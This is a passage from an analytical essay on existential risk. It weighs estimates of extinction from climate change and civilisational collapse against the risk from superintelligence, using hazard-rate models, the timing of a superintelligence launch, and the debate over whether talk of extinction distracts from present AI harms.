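Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to justify a figure above 1 in 1,000. He argues that climate change has little to do with the rivalries between the United States and China or Russia. He finds it more plausible that failed harvests could cause unrest in South Asia and make a war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, more likely. Even for those wars, he thinks other causes matter much more. Researchers broadly agree that poverty and weak government have so far done more than the climate to cause civil wars, but they disagree about the future.

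Kemp and colleagues compared the locations of today's fragile states with the places where the average temperature could exceed 29°C by about 2070, and found a "striking overlap". Many of these states may become richer and better governed by then. If they don't, the past may be a poor guide to how much conflict the heat will cause.

Halstead probably assumes a smaller danger from war than Ord does. With Ord's figure for war, Halstead's best guess would make climate change responsible for less than a thousandth of that danger, which seems too low for something that could disrupt farming in several nuclear-armed countries. A share of a few per cent is at least as plausible, and would make the indirect risk from climate change about as large as the direct risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000. Even with a 20% share, the two risks would add up to only about 1 in 230, far below Ord's 1 in 10 for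 AI.

Adding these estimates can exaggerate the total, because the same catastrophe may be counted twice. For example, a nuclear war that a failed monsoon helped to start could appear under both climate change and war.

### Whether the survivors would die out

Luisa Rodriguez has studied the step from collapse to extinction, which Kemp's story covers only briefly. She assumes that industrial farming, water, power and other essential systems have failed almost everywhere for more than six months, and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

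| Catastrophe | Initial survivors | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 50% of people but leaves infrastructure intact | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| A nuclear war and nuclear winter kill 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| A war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She expects many more people to die after the initial disaster. In the first case, leftover supplies would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, and people would fight over what remained. But a smaller population could live on the supplies for perhaps a decade while it learned to farm, fish and hunt. Hunting and gathering could support about 10 million people worldwide, and traditional farming could support far more.

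History gives some reason to doubt that people would learn to survive in time. In the 1840s, more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations. Rodriguez replies that a best-selling survival guide contains nearly all the information such explorers lacked. Survivors would also have knives, matches and plastic sheeting, and many would already be subsistence farmers, who probably number between 1 and 2 billion today.

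The species could recover from a very small number of survivors. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes. She points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Survivors would probably live in scattered groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance of extinction is *pⁿ*. For 800,000 survivors, this gives:

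| Groups | Each has an 80% chance of dying out | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.02% | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 17% | 43% | 92% |

The bottom row looks worst only because it gives a group of 100,000 the same chance of dying out as a group of 1,000. Rodriguez thinks that chance should be set no higher than 80% for the larger group. She expects extinction to become more likely than not once the number of people who survive the initial disaster falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

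The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 5% chance of a single event that would kill every group, such as a disease that survived in animals and kept returning, the total risk would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez recognises this problem but thinks distance would protect some groups from most droughts, epidemics and wars.

Her analysis also applies better to nuclear war than to climate change. She expects a nuclear winter to last ten years at most, after which ordinary farming could resume. Global warming would last for thousands of years, so survivors would have to adapt to it rather than wait for it to end. She notes that more frequent storms and droughts could change her conclusions.

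Rodriguez calls the work a first step, and she spent only about an hour on some of the questions. Few others have tried to answer them. According to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no university has a department for the subject. Her numbers are rough, but killing 99.99% of people would still leave 800 times her highest figure for the minimum population needed.

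### Whether they could rebuild

Survivors might live for thousands of years without regaining modern industry. Past collapses suggest that they could recover farming, which people invented independently in several parts of the world. Survivors would also start with crops and animals that earlier farmers had bred.

Past collapses also show that people can lose skills for a long time. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell in about 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for some 400 years. They recovered it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no such neighbours to learn from, but they would still have millions of books.

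There is much less evidence about rebuilding industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It began in Britain, where miners could reach coal with simple tools, and then spread to other countries. In Kemp's scenario, people who try to repeat it find that the remaining fuel takes too much energy to extract. Drilling a deep oil well, for example, requires oil-powered machinery.

Halstead cites estimates that people could still extract fossil fuels containing between 1 and 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. By 2017, they had released about 0.43 trillion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement. But the estimates of remaining fuel assume modern equipment, and some of that fuel would require better coal technology than exists now. Leaving coal in the ground would limit warming and save fuel for people who might have to rebuild after a collapse.

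Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists. They would need fewer new mines, because the ruins of cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. They could make iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian companies still do, and get power from rivers. A commenter on Rodriguez's analysis adds that if half the population died, the survivors could shut down the worse half of the oil wells and have more fuel per person. That would help only if they kept enough industry to run the remaining wells.

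Depleted fuels would thus probably make a second industrialisation slower, but not necessarily impossible. A permanent failure to reindustrialise would be an existential catastrophe even though people would still be alive. If the risk from natural dangers stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, and nothing else threatened the survivors, they would last a million years on average.

### Deaths that don't threaten the species

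Climate change could kill an enormous number of people even if it is very unlikely to cause extinction. Halstead cites a study that projects about 5 million extra deaths a year from changing temperatures by 2100 if the world warms by 4.4°C. If the yearly number rose steadily from zero in 2026, about 185 million people would die by the end of the century. Halstead thinks the projection is probably too high, partly because it assumes slow economic growth and leaves out some ways of adapting. With 2.7°C of warming, the study projects about 1 million deaths a year by 2100, or 37 million in total if the yearly number rose in the same way.

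Neither total includes famine or war. Kemp and colleagues use the term "global decimation" for a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity and severely disrupts essential systems such as food. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths, but over 7 billion people could survive.

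## Which danger would arrive first, and which is more pressing

Climate change is already killing people, so its deaths have come before any from superintelligence. It is much less clear whether a global collapse, from climate change or anything else, would come before superintelligence. A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on what someone already believes about each.

### The odds of coming first

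The calculation uses hazard rates, the yearly chances of events that haven't happened yet. If an event's rate is constant, the median wait, within which it has an even chance of happening, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. A median wait of three years for superintelligence therefore means a rate of 0.231 a year, and a median of 50 years means 0.0139.

Suppose superintelligence has a constant rate *a*, collapse has a constant rate *c*, and neither affects the other. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio *a* to *c*. The ratio never changes, so the chance that superintelligence comes first is

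*a* / (*a* + *c*).

The inputs below are illustrative. A three-year median is close to what the AI Futures Project expects, and a 50-year median is longer than the typical expert's forecast for AGI. The writers who fear collapse don't give a yearly probability. A rate of 1% a year is fairly pessimistic, since it implies a 63% chance of collapse within a century.

| Median wait for superintelligence | Superintelligence first, if collapse has a rate of 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
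|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 99.6% | 96% | 89% |
| 10 years | 99% | 87% | 70% |
| 20 years | 97% | 78% | 54% |
| 50 years | 93% | 58% | 32% |

Collapse is more likely than superintelligence to come first only if its annual rate is higher. That rate would have to exceed 1.4% if the median estimate for superintelligence's arrival is 50 years away, and 23% if it is three years away. Someone who thought the two medians equally likely, and put the rate of collapse at 1% a year, would give superintelligence a 77% chance of coming first.

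These percentages cover all future time. In the 50-year case with a 1% collapse rate, there is a 30% chance that superintelligence comes first within the next 30 years, a 21% chance that collapse does, and a 49% chance that neither happens by then.

A third danger could arrive before either superintelligence or climate and social collapse. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that one capable person with an engineered disease could make superintelligence irrelevant to humanity's future. In the 50-year case, adding a third danger with a rate of 1% a year lowers the chance that superintelligence comes first from 58% to 41%.

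### From coming first to killing everyone

Suppose, in the 50-year case, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it comes first, and that collapse has a 1% chance if it comes first. The chance of extinction is then 0.58 × 0.10, or 5.8%, from superintelligence and 0.42 × 0.01, or about 0.4%, from collapse. Superintelligence is only slightly more likely to come first, but it accounts for about 14 times as much of the risk as collapse does.

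The ranking depends on the inputs, and changing one of them enough can reverse it.

| Change to the 50-year case | Extinction after superintelligence comes first | Extinction after collapse comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Median wait for superintelligence falls to 3 years | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone falls from 10% to 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Chance that collapse kills everyone rises from 1% to 20% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
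| Collapse rate rises from 1% to 15% a year | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The reversal in the third row is the easiest to defend. A figure near 0.5% would fit the superforecasters' estimate for 2100. The fourth row assumes a collapse far deadlier than most of those Luisa Rodriguez studied. The last row assumes that collapse is more likely than not within five years, which hardly anyone expects.

The table leaves out any superintelligence that people build after a collapse. If they eventually built one in half of those cases, with the same 10% risk, that would add about two percentage points to the 5.8%.

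### What constant rates leave out

A constant rate assumes that the chance of superintelligence arriving in the next year, if it hasn't already, is the same however long we have waited. If the median wait is three years and superintelligence still hasn't arrived after ten, the formula implies a median of three more years, but a sensible forecaster would by then suspect that the forecast was wrong. The real rate may start low, rise as AI takes over more AI research, and fall again if progress stalls.

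The danger of collapse probably changes over time too, because the planet is getting hotter. Suppose the collapse rate is 0.2% a year for 25 years and 2% a year after that. If the median arrival time for superintelligence is three years, it comes first 99% of the time, because it usually arrives before the collapse rate rises. If the median is 50 years, it comes first 56% of the time.

### Risks that build up and risks met once

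In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it adds up over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and it doesn't grow just because the move takes longer or happens later. The standard example is creating the first superintelligence.

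Climate change is mostly a state risk, though an unusual one, since each year's carbon dioxide emissions also add to the danger in later years. It could also involve a step risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, notes that a project to cool the planet might permanently reduce climate risk but could cause a catastrophe if people botched it.

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but other existential risks keep adding up in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On Ord's estimates, existential risks other than AI add up to roughly 0.07% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 15 times as much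 risk as it added. If research lowered the risk by less than 0.07 points a year, delay would increase the total risk.

In Binder's model, the best time to launch a superintelligence is when waiting one more year would raise the chance of a safe launch by a proportion equal to the chance that some other disaster kills everyone in that year. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year and the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk is down to about 1%. If that risk started at 50%, this would take about 39 years.

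A government that fears for its own survival may accept much more risk. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by an enemy, the same formula would justify launching at a risk of about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, because it could lower the risk enough for a frightened government to launch while the risk was still too high for humanity as a whole.

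In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now and favors a much shorter delay. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching at once would increase average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone was above 97%. When he allows for safety research, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

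Much of the gap between 39 years and less than ten comes from how each model defines the danger of waiting. Binder counts human extinction, while Bostrom counts any death, including death from old age, which he puts at about 2.5% a year. Putting 2.5% into Binder's formula cuts the wait from 39 years to about nine. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for later work, though they would lose the most from a launch that killed everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

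### Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's derailment estimate

In June 2023, Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer estimated the chance that some other disaster would delay AI. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considers AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed to reach it, including the probability that nothing would derail progress.

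| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it until 2043 |
|---|---|
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe economic depression | 95% |
| All three | 60% |

The remaining 40% risk, spread evenly over 20 years, is a hazard rate of about 2.6% a year. This is higher than the 1% for collapse, as expected, since a derailment can be much milder. For example, a war over Taiwan could cut off most advanced chips while society in Europe and America carried on. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to use lower derailment risks. At 2.6% a year, the risk over three years is about 7%.

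No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since then. The AI time horizon that METR measures kept growing despite the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. But the estimate implies a 91% chance of no derailment in the first three and a half years, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence against it.

Their overall figure of less than 1% looks much harder to defend after the progress of 2026, but it hasn't been refuted. They excluded AI that is superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven, and AI is still uneven. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, yet Dwarkesh Patel still couldn't get GPT-6 to edit his videos.

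### How AI and climate change affect each other

The formula for which event comes first assumes that the two dangers don't affect each other, but they do. A collapse would probably delay superintelligence by breaking the supply chain for chips. AI contributes to climate change because some of the electricity it uses comes from coal and gas.

AI's direct effect on the climate is small so far. In its 2025 report on AI, the International Energy Agency expected electricity for data centres to cause less than 2% of the world's energy emissions in 2035. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI tools, for example to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy emissions by around 5%. But companies may not use AI in this way. AI can also help oil companies find more oil, and when a process becomes cheaper, people often do more of it. The net effect on emissions would be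 worse if data centres grew much faster than the agency expected and ran mainly on gas.

AI could also make climate change harder to deal with politically. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm from existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For instance, if fake videos left voters unable to agree on basic facts, it would be harder for governments to pass a carbon tax. The paper describes possible mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research.

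The hope that a superintelligence will do what people want and find a cheap way to take carbon dioxide out of the air is a poor reason to postpone cutting emissions. With a median arrival time of 50 years, there is only about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives in the next 30 years, and carbon dioxide will keep building up in the meantime.

### First and most pressing

The danger that comes first may not be the one that most needs work now, just as a student with a short quiz on Monday and a final exam on Friday shouldn't spend the whole weekend on the quiz. Which danger is more pressing also depends on how much harm each would do, how long the remedy takes, and how much difference extra effort would make.

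One way to compare the harm is to multiply the number of people who would die by the probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people comes to about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI experts' 3% comes to 240 million. The study John Halstead cites implies about 37 million deaths from changing temperatures by 2100 if the world warms by 2.7°C. That is close to the AI total based on the superforecasters' figure, but less than a sixth of the total based on the experts' figure. The climate total leaves out famine and war, and the AI totals leave out everyone who would never be born. People who think human extinction is worse than the same number of deaths without extinction will give AI more weight.

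Slow remedies have to start early. A coal plant built in 2026 could still be running in the 2060s, and alignment may also take decades. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year implies about 50 years of research, so if superintelligence were 30 years away, that research should have begun 20 years ago.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) took the opposite view. It accepted that misaligned superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but said there was "still plenty of time" because the technology seemed remote. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic provided evidence to the contrary. Even if superintelligence is decades away, whether there is "plenty of time" also depends on how long alignment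 takes, which nobody knows.

The next billion dollars can sometimes do more good if spent on the smaller danger. The world already invests about $2 trillion a year in clean energy and only a tiny fraction of that in AI safety, so AI safety may still offer some cheap gains. But nobody can say how much a new alignment paper lowers the chance of extinction, whereas engineers can calculate how much carbon dioxide a new solar farm saves. If a billion dollars could cut either a 5.8% risk by a thousandth of its size or a 0.4% risk by a fiftieth, spending it on the smaller risk would achieve slightly more, a reduction of 0.008 percentage points instead of 0.006.

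### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the extinction argument diverts attention and money from harms that AI is already causing. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls it an "ideological distraction". He separates observable risks, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He argues that confusing the two misdirects policy and funding, lets the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

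El Louadi's evidence that the danger is speculative stops in November 2025, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. He supports the distraction charge mainly by quoting other critics, and doesn't measure how much money or attention has moved. He also rates the concentration of power as hard to address, so extra effort may achieve more on another problem even if this one is real and present.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point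 scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in all groups considered more likely than a catastrophe.

In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint that the topic may distract from those harms. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so one or two results this close to significance could easily be due to chance.

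This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about governments, which are El Louadi's main concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Someone answering a survey can rate every danger eight out of ten, but a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose. The experiments also compared two kinds of harm from AI, so they can't show whether fear of superintelligence draws attention away from climate change.

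Critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that technology executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but doubts that talk of extinction made them prominent.

Brookings reports that policymakers at the 2025 AI summit in Paris moved away from existential risk. This shift offers a possible test of whether talk of extinction had been crowding out work on present harms. If it had, laws and funding to deal with those harms should have grown faster after the summit.

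People who fear extinction may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Ten months after they wrote, Jacob Coxon's post reached 100 million views, which shows that a warning of extinction can get the public's attention, though attention isn't the same as lasting action.
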